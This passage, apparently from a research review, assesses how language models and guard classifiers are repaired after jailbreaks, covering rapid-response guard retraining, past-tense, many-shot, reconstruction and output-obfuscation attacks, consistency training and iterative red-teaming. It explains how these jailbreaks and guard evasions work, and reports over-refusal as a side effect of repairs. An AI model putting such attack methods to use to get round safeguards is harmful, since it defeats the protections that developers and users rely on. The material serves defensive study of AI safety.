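The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each protected by Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues ran every strategy on 100 harmful behaviors for training, another 100 to test defenses against the same strategies (held-out instances), and another 100 to test them against variants of those strategies (held-out variants). No behavior appears in two sets, so a defense can't pass by memorizing the topics it trained on. To measure over-refusal, they used WildChat user prompts that had passed filters for inappropriate content.

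With one example per strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the variants. Peng and colleagues also express these results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15. The two forms are equivalent:

reduction factor = 1 / (1 − share removed)

A 93.6% reduction on the variants is a factor of about 15.6 (1 / 0.064). A 99.6% reduction on the same strategies is a factor of 250 (1 / 0.004). The published factor of 240 is slightly lower because it corresponds to 99.58%, which rounds to 99.6%. Out of every 1,000 attacks that used to succeed, about four still did on the same strategies and 64 on the variants, a bigger difference than the percentages suggest.

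Regular expressions also did well on the same strategies, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example, but their performance dropped much more on the variants. This is probably because the patterns rely on text shared by prompts built with the same method. Skeleton Key prompts, for instance, tend to include an instruction for the model to update its behavior, and a pattern that matches this wording will catch many of them. Misspellings, Base64 and Morse code keep the strategy but change the characters, so the old patterns no longer match. A fine-tuned language model can use more than exact wording, but the embedding defense also declined sharply, so a representation of meaning was not enough by itself.

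### The value of more variants and a stronger generator

Peng and colleagues varied the number of generation attempts but kept the training set the same size by repeating examples when they had fewer. With only copies of the observed jailbreak, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both tests. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. Since the amount of data didn't change, the gain came from its variety. The failure rates of regular expressions and embeddings roughly halved. The defensive prompt beat guard fine-tuning and regular expressions when there were no generated variants, but barely improved as the number of variants grew.

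The strength of the generating model mattered less. The models ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and switching from the weakest to the strongest lowered the fine-tuned guard's failure rate by about 40%, though not at every step. It hardly helped the other defenses. A more capable model may also have stronger safety training and so be harder to use for writing attacks. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to generate many variants with a mid-sized model than a few with the largest one.

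### Reasons to read the results cautiously

The people who built the defenses also chose the variants, and some variants differ from the training attacks much less than others. Morse code changes the form of the attack, while the many-shot variant only makes the prompt longer. The original many-shot attack never got past Llama Guard 2, so Peng and colleagues added a sentence to each example telling the guard to rate the message as safe. If the longer version has the same sentence, a guard can catch it by recognizing that sentence alone.

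The benchmark also includes no attacks made in response to the new guard. Its test prompts come from methods chosen in advance, while a real attacker would notice which prompts the guard blocks and change them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks around it.

The low refusal rate partly results from how Peng and colleagues set up the guard. A guard gives each prompt a score, and the system blocks prompts that score above a threshold. After fine-tuning, they adjusted the threshold so that the system refused as often on the training data as it had before. This is a fair way to compare guards because it shows how many more attacks one guard catches than another at the same refusal rate. But it means the small rise in refusals on WildChat is not independent evidence that the guard learned to avoid blocking harmless prompts.

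The benign training and test prompts both came from WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on. Peng and colleagues concede that the fine-tuned guard may have partly adapted to WildChat. Its refusal rate could be higher on prompts from a different group of users.

More seriously, neither the training data nor the test set was designed to include harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues' results showed that a test made of other benign prompts can miss heavy over-refusal of jailbreak-like ones. A guard that learned to block every request inside an unfinished Python script could still block few of the filtered WildChat prompts.

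### What a repaired guard reveals about repairing a model

A guard only sorts inputs into two groups, so updating it can't damage the protected model's mathematics or writing, and developers don't need to check for lost capabilities. They can also change the guard's blocking threshold after training. A fine-tuned model has no comparable setting, so a developer who finds that it refuses too much usually has to train it again.

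The experiment is evidence that one jailbreak, expanded into many varied prompts, is enough to teach a classifier to recognize its strategy and, to a lesser degree, altered forms of it. It does not establish whether the answering model would learn as much from the same prompts paired with refusals. That training could also make the model refuse many harmless requests, as happened with models trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. The A3 agent, a later case, also starts from a single bad answer but retrains the answering model instead of a classifier.

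A guard also leaves the model itself as easy to jailbreak as before. This matters when an attack gets past the guard, or when someone downloads Llama or Mistral and runs it without one.

### Patching every 24 hours

Speed is the main advantage of this approach, and it affects how developers should measure safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in the setting where people will use it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer that retrains both its assistant and its guards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. The developer finds these jailbreaks through output classifiers, the internet and a bounty program that pays people to report them.

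The threat in the example is a novice who needs weeks or months of help to cause large-scale harm. To estimate how much the safeguards slow such a person down, the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how long its members take to get answers. Because the developer patches jailbreaks daily, the unadjusted test would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on most requests in a domain, can use it on the whole set in an afternoon. A real novice can use only a few answers a day because the rest of the work takes time, and by the next day a patch may have closed the jailbreak.

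Clymer and colleagues propose patching each jailbreak during the red-team test, after 24 hours or after as many successful requests as a novice could use in a day, whichever comes first. In their example, that number is three. If the test has 30 requests and each patch completely closes the jailbreak it targets, the red-teamer needs ten jailbreaks instead of one.

That calculation depends on the patch covering the whole class of attacks. If the patch blocks only the submitted prompts, the red-teamer can reword them and continue. When jailbreaks are too rare to test this properly, Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each one into several variations and giving them to different members of the red team. This gives the developer more cases for measuring how well patching works, and it resembles a test on held-out variants.

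Developers also have to patch quickly relative to how fast the harm develops. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer in their model a month to bring rising risk back under control. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. They call the model's settings highly uncertain and think a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that develop much faster. Peng and colleagues likewise warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

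Patching also can't start until someone notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterward. In practice this requires a second layer of monitoring. Anthropic describes one in its safeguards plan, which combines real-time guards with more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline.

### Anthropic's experience with retraining guards

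*Rapid Poison* (2026) states that Anthropic's production safeguards use the Rapid Response method, and warns that attackers could contaminate the training data. The Rapid Response guard learns what an observed attack looks like. For Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues instead specified the content to block. They also had a model invent attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, so the classifiers could train on attacks that nobody had yet tried on them.

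Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more often than later versions. The updated guards added few refusals on production traffic, but they were tested with automated attacks instead. They cut the success rate of held-out jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The results from human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty program found one universal jailbreak.

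Further testing uncovered two classes of attack that more training data might not have fixed. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something harmless, such as a set of computer functions, and tells the model to reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A guard that receives only the output lacks the information to identify what the flavorings stand for, however many examples it has trained on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic therefore replaced the separate input and output guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. An existing input guard worked in this role without special training.

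Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by half, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally vulnerable and every query independent, a split at least this favorable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time. In the final version, which adds a first check that takes little compute and is based on the model's internal activity, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

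That version refused 0.05% of production traffic over a month. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% refused by the old design as rebuilt for the same study. The extra computation required fell more clearly, from 23.7% for the first generation to about 1%.

Bounty results can also overstate a guard's strength. No participant found a universal jailbreak for an interim two-stage version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic has also described how government testers built a system that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak until it became universal. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

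The closest public example of a rapid response to a single report came in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the guards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained guard blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

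The 99% applies to the specific technique in the Amazon report, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for altered versions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that US agencies reproduce each newly reported jailbreak and its variants, which would provide that figure. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that scores how many different tasks an attack works on, but not how broadly a fix works.

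The new guard also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Some of this over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so users may still get an answer, but perhaps a worse one.

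Anthropic later used targeted data to reduce over-refusal in biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the guard's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from those rules, and retrained the guard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic says the new guard still generally catches harmful requests but gives no rate, so it is unclear whether the guard now misses more attacks.

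## One category at a time: past-tense requests, many-shot prompts and combined attacks

Some failure categories are narrow enough to define in one sentence, which makes it easier to see what a repair changed. One such category is harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that many models which refused to explain how to do something harmful would explain how people used to do it.

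The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with 20 attempts at each, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt drew a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o's failure rate was 1% on the direct requests and 88% on the reworded ones. Training against a different category of attack didn't help R2D2, an open model whose developers had trained it to resist optimized strings of characters appended to requests. It failed on 98% of the reworded requests. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date. The experiment on repairing the past-tense failure is still useful because it tested the same refusals in several training mixtures.

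### How large a share of refusals to add

Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They kept another 50 requests for testing. To limit over-refusal, they added ordinary conversations from OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

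| Share of refusals in the training mix | Attack success, GPT-4 as judge | Attack success, Llama-3 70B as judge | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

At a 5% share the attack stopped working, and larger shares only made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best mixture probably lies between 2% and 5%, a range nobody tested. The test also used only 50 requests, so a 2% success rate means one success, and zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

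Every mixture contained the same number of refusals. The researchers raised the share of refusals by adding fewer ordinary conversations, about 19,300 in the 2% mix and about 900 in the 30% mix. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so a model that starts refusing too readily does badly on thousands of conversations in the 2% mix but on only a few hundred in the 30% mix. The total amount of training also changed, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the share.

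Ordinary conversations are also an imprecise way to prevent over-refusal, as the comparison of generic and matched data by Xue and colleagues showed. For past-tense requests, the obvious benign counterparts are questions about the past, such as how people made candles in the 18th century or how a famous bank robbery happened. Andriushchenko and Flammarion matched their harmless test requests by topic, not by tense, so a model that had learned to refuse awkward questions about history could still have scored well. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It tested a different defense on three diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. Many of the extra refusals on XSTest fell in a few categories, and questions about historical events were among those affected in all three models.

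The repair clearly worked on requests outside the training data, since the 50 test requests were new. It is unknown whether it also worked on other variants of the attack. Rewording requests in the future tense had also worked on the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, for only 25% of requests, but the researchers did not test this on the repaired models.

They attribute the original failure to mismatched generalization, because refusal training contained few past-tense examples. Refusal training tends to carry over from English to other languages, and they suggest that models represent a concept similarly in different languages but have to represent tenses differently. If so, each distinction that models represent differently, as they do tense, may need its own training examples. They also suggest that models treat questions about the past as more benign than questions about the future. That assumption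 is usually sensible, so correcting it calls for harmless historical questions in the training data as much as harmful ones.

### Many-shot prompts: a repair that a longer prompt undoes

A past-tense request either works or doesn't, but an attacker can strengthen a many-shot jailbreak by adding more examples. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that five such examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. Claude 2.0 is also long out of date, but the paper's main result is about how the attack's effectiveness grows with the number of examples, and that pattern is more likely to hold for newer models.

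They found that the attack's effect follows a power law in the number of examples, n:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, so a lower value on the left means a more successful attack. C sets where the curve starts, α sets how fast the attack improves as the prompt gets longer, and K is a floor. When K is zero, plotting both sides on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, with C determining the intercept and α the slope.

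A repair can raise this line, flatten it, or both. Ordinary safety training raised it. Anil and colleagues then tried targeted training data, fine-tuning the model on harmless responses to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, along with benign many-shot prompts. When they tested the model on attacks with up to 30 examples, the intercept had risen again, but the slope had barely changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks of the same length, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result.

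An invented example shows why the slope matters. Suppose K is 0, α is 0.5 and C is 8, and one repair doubles C to 16. A different repair, shown in the last column, leaves C at 8 and halves α to 0.25.

| Examples in the prompt | P before repair | P with a higher intercept | P with a flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
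| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 4,096 | 88.2% | 77.9% | 36.8% |

The first repair raises the number of examples an attacker needs to reach a 36.8% failure rate from 64 to 256. Multiplying C by r multiplies the required number of examples by r^(1/α), which here is 2², or four. The second repair, which flattens the slope, raises the number to 4,096. But a developer who tested both repairs with a single example would pick the first, because it cuts the failure rate about 3,000-fold while the second does nothing. At 16 examples the two repairs give the same failure rate, so a test has to cover several prompt lengths to show how they differ.

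Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the work for general readers, says that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". That is fair, though for much longer prompts it depends on the curve continuing beyond the 30 examples used to test the targeted repair. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough for a model that can read only short prompts, but object that attackers can lower it again by adding a second technique. When they added an instruction to begin the reply with an agreeable phrase, the model became more likely to give a harmful answer at every prompt length they tried.

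The slope is hard to change because the attack probably relies on in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which developers want to keep. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. Larger models tended to learn faster from the examples, so the attack worked better on them. Examples from many other categories of harm could draw out deceptive content, although examples from only one other category could not. Stopping the model from learning from any examples would flatten the slope, but it would also make long prompts much less useful.

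In one test, changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. Placing warnings before and after the user's text cut the success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61% to 2%, while placing examples of refusals before the text cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left the warnings' effect on ordinary requests for later work, so they did not report an over-refusal rate.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it is not limited to Anthropic's models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed safety example to the prompt, which requires no training.

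### Attacks that a model resists one at a time

Adding a second technique to a many-shot prompt made it stronger, so a model that resists several techniques separately may still fail when someone combines them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* makes this argument about gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its attack has three elements: a table that contrasts good and bad examples for supposedly educational purposes, a role as an expert, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm, such as malware and fraud, and report these results:

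| Elements used | Kinds of harm for which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Table and role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Table and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The main result is the rise from 14.3% to 71.4%. The paper defines the success rate as the share of responses that contain harmful content, but these percentages are shares of the seven categories, one and five respectively. It does not explain how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count. If the categories are treated as independent trials and the two attacks were equally strong, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

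The larger problem is that the paper describes the table, the role and the self-rating as techniques that the model resists individually, but only the table was tested alone. The two strongest attacks both include the self-rating, which might work well without the others. Adding the role to the table and self-rating made no difference.

The researchers conclude that safety training has overfitted to individual techniques, and propose that several demands at once leave the model less capacity to judge safety. Neither claim follows from this design, because they trained no models and did not vary the demands while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The educational table might instead give the model a reason to comply, which would be a case of competing objectives. A direct test would train one model on single techniques and another on combinations, then attack both with combinations new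 to both. WildJailbreak's training prompts, which each use two to seven tactics, would be a natural starting point.

Using a single model is also a weakness. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 91 attack templates on 150 small models they had trained, some of which differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds, compared with 67% of pairs where only the seed for later training differed. These models had just a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the strongest combination against gpt-oss-20b may partly reflect one training run, and a developer who repairs the failures found on one model should not assume that the next model will have the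 same ones.

The evidence on combined attacks is therefore weaker than the title suggests. The many-shot experiments are better evidence that combinations can help an attacker, because they compare the same attack with and without a second technique at many prompt lengths. They also show that combining techniques doesn't always help. Adding an optimized string of characters greatly strengthened the attack when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect in long prompts.

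The practical difficulty remains even so, because no developer can write examples for every combination of every technique, known and unknown.

### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, so developers don't have to list the disguises. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Both start by pairing a plain request with the same request inside a wrapper such as a role-play.

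In the first version, bias-augmented consistency training, the model answers the plain request, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. The second version, activation consistency training, instead reduces the difference between the internal activity that the two prompts produce in the model, measured over the text that ends both prompts.

The model generates the refusals, so nobody has to write them. If the developer changes the rules about what to refuse, newly generated answers will reflect the change. The method might also cover undiscovered categories. If the model learns to disregard wrappers in general, a new wrapper should fail because the model already refuses the request inside it. But fine-tuning could equally teach it to recognize only the wrappers in the training set, a risk with any targeted data.

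For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues used role-play, added text, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one hidden inside. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives percentages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with over-refusal calculated from the share of harmless prompts the model answered. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest are sets of harmful requests.

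| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | XSTest prompts refused | Jailbreak-like benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Consistent answers | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Consistent activity | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 3.5 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 36.2 |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |

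Training for consistent answers removed 96% of the failures on ClearHarm, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The training data contained no benign counterparts. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would fix the over-refusal, but they did not test this. The results with WildJailbreak make it plausible. Over-refusal was a smaller problem for the open model Gemma 3 27B, whose refusals of jailbreak-like benign prompts rose from 2.9% to 10.6% while its attack success rate on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%. Training for consistent activity caused few extra refusals of such prompts, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked on Gemini.

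The results don't settle whether the method works on new categories, because the published rates combine wrappers from the training data with unfamiliar ones. The benefit of using the model's own answers is also less clear for jailbreaks than for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. On sycophancy, training Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training it on its own answers lowered the score by about one point. On jailbreaks, training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash gave somewhat weaker protection but much less over-refusal than training on the model's own refusals.

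Consistency training is unsuited to some failures because it can only spread behavior that the model already shows on plain requests. If the model answers a harmful request when asked directly, the training could make it answer the wrapped version more reliably too. Someone also has to decide what the model should ignore. The past tense can disguise a harmful request, but some questions really are about the past, and the examples in a long prompt are usually there for the model to learn from. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

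Later evidence is mixed on whether the effect spreads. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B on one kind of failure and tested it on others. Training for consistent answers to jailbreaks cut a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42, although the model had seen no sycophancy examples. Oddly, it did not reduce the success rate of jailbreaks themselves, which went from 49% to 51% on ClearHarm, so a general resistance to wrappers is an unlikely explanation for the drop in sycophancy. Training the model instead to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers raised its jailbreak failure rate to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

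A fresh attack is a harder test than a fixed set of wrappers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares the original method with one in which the model practices on its own current answers. The model responds to the wrapped request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores each word of the response by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Training then moves the model closer to the copy, so the model gets corrections on what it writes instead of imitating a fixed set of answers.

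On a fixed set of held-out jailbreaks, the two methods performed almost equally, and neither let more than 4% through on any of three models. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each repaired model. With the new method, the attacker succeeded on about 1% of requests or less. With the original method, they report in their results section that it succeeded on about 12% of requests for one model and 4% for another, with an average of 5% across the three. The abstract instead gives an average defense rate of 87%, which would mean the attacker succeeded on 13% of requests, so the size of the gap between the methods is uncertain.

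The methods differed more in their effect on general capability. After jailbreak training with the original method, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three general benchmarks, in science, mathematics and following instructions. It also refused far more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability, but it takes more computation because the model writes new answers throughout training.

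## Repeated rounds of attack and repair: from Phi-3 to ReSI

When Han and colleagues attacked the models they had just repaired, they found new failures. Another round of repair could address them, but each round takes work and can add to over-refusal, so a developer needs to know how much later rounds help. This is hard to judge because most projects publish scores only for the first and last versions of a model.

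### A game against an offensive-language filter

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) provide an early exception in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They borrowed a strategy from secure programming, in which people build a system, others try to break it, and the builders fix what broke. They first trained a guard classifier to label messages as offensive or safe, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

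In each round, crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each point, and saw the classifier's label after every attempt. Dinan and colleagues then retrained the classifier on messages from that round and all earlier rounds, and gave the crowdworkers the new version to fool.

| Round | Classifier under attack | Average score out of 5 | Attempts that succeeded |
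|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | After one repair | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | After two repairs | 1.6 | 18.3% |
| 4, inside a conversation | After three repairs | 2.89 | 76.8% |

Each row records a new attack by people who could adapt to the current classifier. The first repair removed 58% of successful attempts and the second removed 41% of those that remained, so the second round was still worth running.

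In the fourth round, the crowdworkers had to continue an existing conversation, and fooling the classifier became easier again. Context let them write messages that were offensive only as replies. For example, when one speaker said they loved to read, a crowdworker answered that reading the menu doesn't count. The size of the setback is unclear because the round's two figures don't match. If 76.8% of attempts succeeded and each point allowed two attempts, the average score should have been about 4.7, not 2.89. The same calculation fits the first three rounds well. By either figure, three rounds of repair against single messages left the classifier poorly prepared for conversations.

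The attacks also changed in content. When Dinan and colleagues simply asked people for offensive messages, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. That share fell to 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, while the word "not" became more common. On test messages from the third round, a classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 59.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. A classifier trained on an equal number of the ordinary offensive messages scored 13.7.

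After the repairs, the classifier flagged more harmless comments as offensive. On the Wikipedia test set, the share of flagged comments that were actually offensive fell from 85.3% before the first repair to 71.4% after the third. The classifier also caught slightly more offensive comments, so these figures imply that false alarms rose to about two and a half times their earlier number. Training on the ordinary offensive messages raised false alarms by only about a quarter. One likely reason is that the safe training examples were friendly small talk. There were nine of them for every offensive message, but none resembled a veiled insult.

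### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Dinan and colleagues suggested trying the same loop on models that generate text. Microsoft later used one for Phi-3, a family of models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a cycle with five stages:

1. The training team collects safety data.
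2. It trains the model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, mixing the safety data with ordinary preference data.
3. It runs automated tests on several versions, trained on different data, and picks candidates for release.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of the training team, attacks the candidates.
5. The test results and the red team's findings show which weaknesses the next batch of data should address.

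Public datasets covered a wide range of harms, and the team improved some of these datasets by having GPT-4 rewrite the responses. The team also created its own examples for specific risks that the red team reported. Haider and colleagues do not say how many examples the team created or how it wrote them, so their report is more useful for understanding how a company organizes the loop than for reproducing it.

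The red team worked through four scenarios, based on common ways in which users might try to get harmful content.

| Attacker | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly for harmful content | A GPT-4 attacker asks over five or eight turns |
| Intermediate | Adds an encoding such as Base64 or a public jailbreak | Gets the model to agree to a series of prompts first, or escalates step by step |

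The team chose its harm categories from Microsoft's internal standard, and these did not necessarily match the categories in the training data. This helps because a red team that tests only for harms the trainers considered will miss any they overlooked.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content on a set of the red team's prompts. But the same team's findings had guided the repair, so some of the training data addressed failures that these prompts or similar ones had exposed. The models improved against techniques the red team had already used, but this result doesn't measure how they would respond to a different red team, or to the same one after it had time to adapt.

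The 75% figure also does not measure what repetition added. Haider and colleagues compare models with and without safety training, so the figure includes whatever a single ordinary round would have achieved. They write that repeated rounds were necessary to address a realistic range of risks. This may be true, but they publish no scores for the intermediate versions.

The effect of the cycle on over-refusal is also unknown because XSTest results are available only for the final models, which refused many harmless prompts.

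| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Haider and colleagues interpret these numbers as the familiar tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. That describes the difference between Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium well, but it doesn't justify Phi-3-medium's result, since Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts and only a fifth as many safe ones.

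Another comparison suggests that the gains against jailbreaks were smaller than the 75% implies. In one of Microsoft's automated tests, a model such as GPT-4 played an attacker who tried to talk the target model out of its safety rules. The Phi-3 models gave a response with at least some harm in 10.7% to 12.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, an older and smaller model that refused almost nothing on XSTest. The comparison is only suggestive because Phi-2 differs from the Phi-3 models in more than the repair.

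In August 2024 Microsoft announced a multilingual successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, and fluent speakers attacked it by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages. But role-play over several turns led it to produce sexual and violent content, hate speech and fake news in every language. The classifier that Dinan and colleagues had repaired three times also did badly on conversation.

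### Replaying old prompts and searching for new ones

Human red teams are slow, so researchers had already begun to automate both attack and repair. In *MART* (2023), one language model writes attacks and another learns to respond to them safely. The attacker then adapts to the improved target, and the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the target's rate of unsafe responses had fallen by 84.7% as measured by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), but by only 53.7% as measured by human evaluators. If both measures started from the same rate, people would have found about three times as many remaining failures as the reward model did. The results of an automated loop therefore depend on the judge. *MTSA* (2025) applied multi-round red-teaming to conversations of several turns, which *MART* had left for future work.

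In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tested a repaired model on held-out prompts and then searched it for new failures. The Phi-3 report lacks this comparison.

Their search fills a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far. At every step, the program takes a prompt from one cell and picks a second cell to improve, favoring those with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the second cell's risk and style, so a role-play about planning a crime can become a misspelled request about fraud. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The prompt that produced the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

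The program also discards rewrites that are too similar to the original prompt. Without this filter, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the grid filled with near copies. A developer who wants training data should probably accept the lower rate, because varied examples are more useful for a repair.

To repair Llama 2-chat 7B, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times, which gave 1,500 prompts. They fine-tuned the model on refusals of the prompts from 12 runs and kept the prompts from the other three for testing. Then they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model.

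| Test | Before repair | After repair | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Fresh search | 92% | 39% | 58% |

The low attack success rate on the held-out prompts is limited evidence that the problem was solved, because those prompts came from the same search against the original model as the training prompts and probably exploited many of the same weaknesses. The fresh search could try something else whenever the repaired model refused, and after 2,000 steps it had found working attacks for about 39 of the 100 combinations. The two percentages measure slightly different things. The second counts combinations for which a long search eventually succeeded, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

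The repair had little effect on general skills. Scores on MMLU and a mathematics test fell by less than one percentage point, and an automated helpfulness score dropped from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these tests focused on harmless prompts that look like attacks, and the training data, which consisted entirely of attacks and refusals, included none. As in the WildJailbreak experiments, the model could therefore have refused many of these harmless prompts without anyone noticing.

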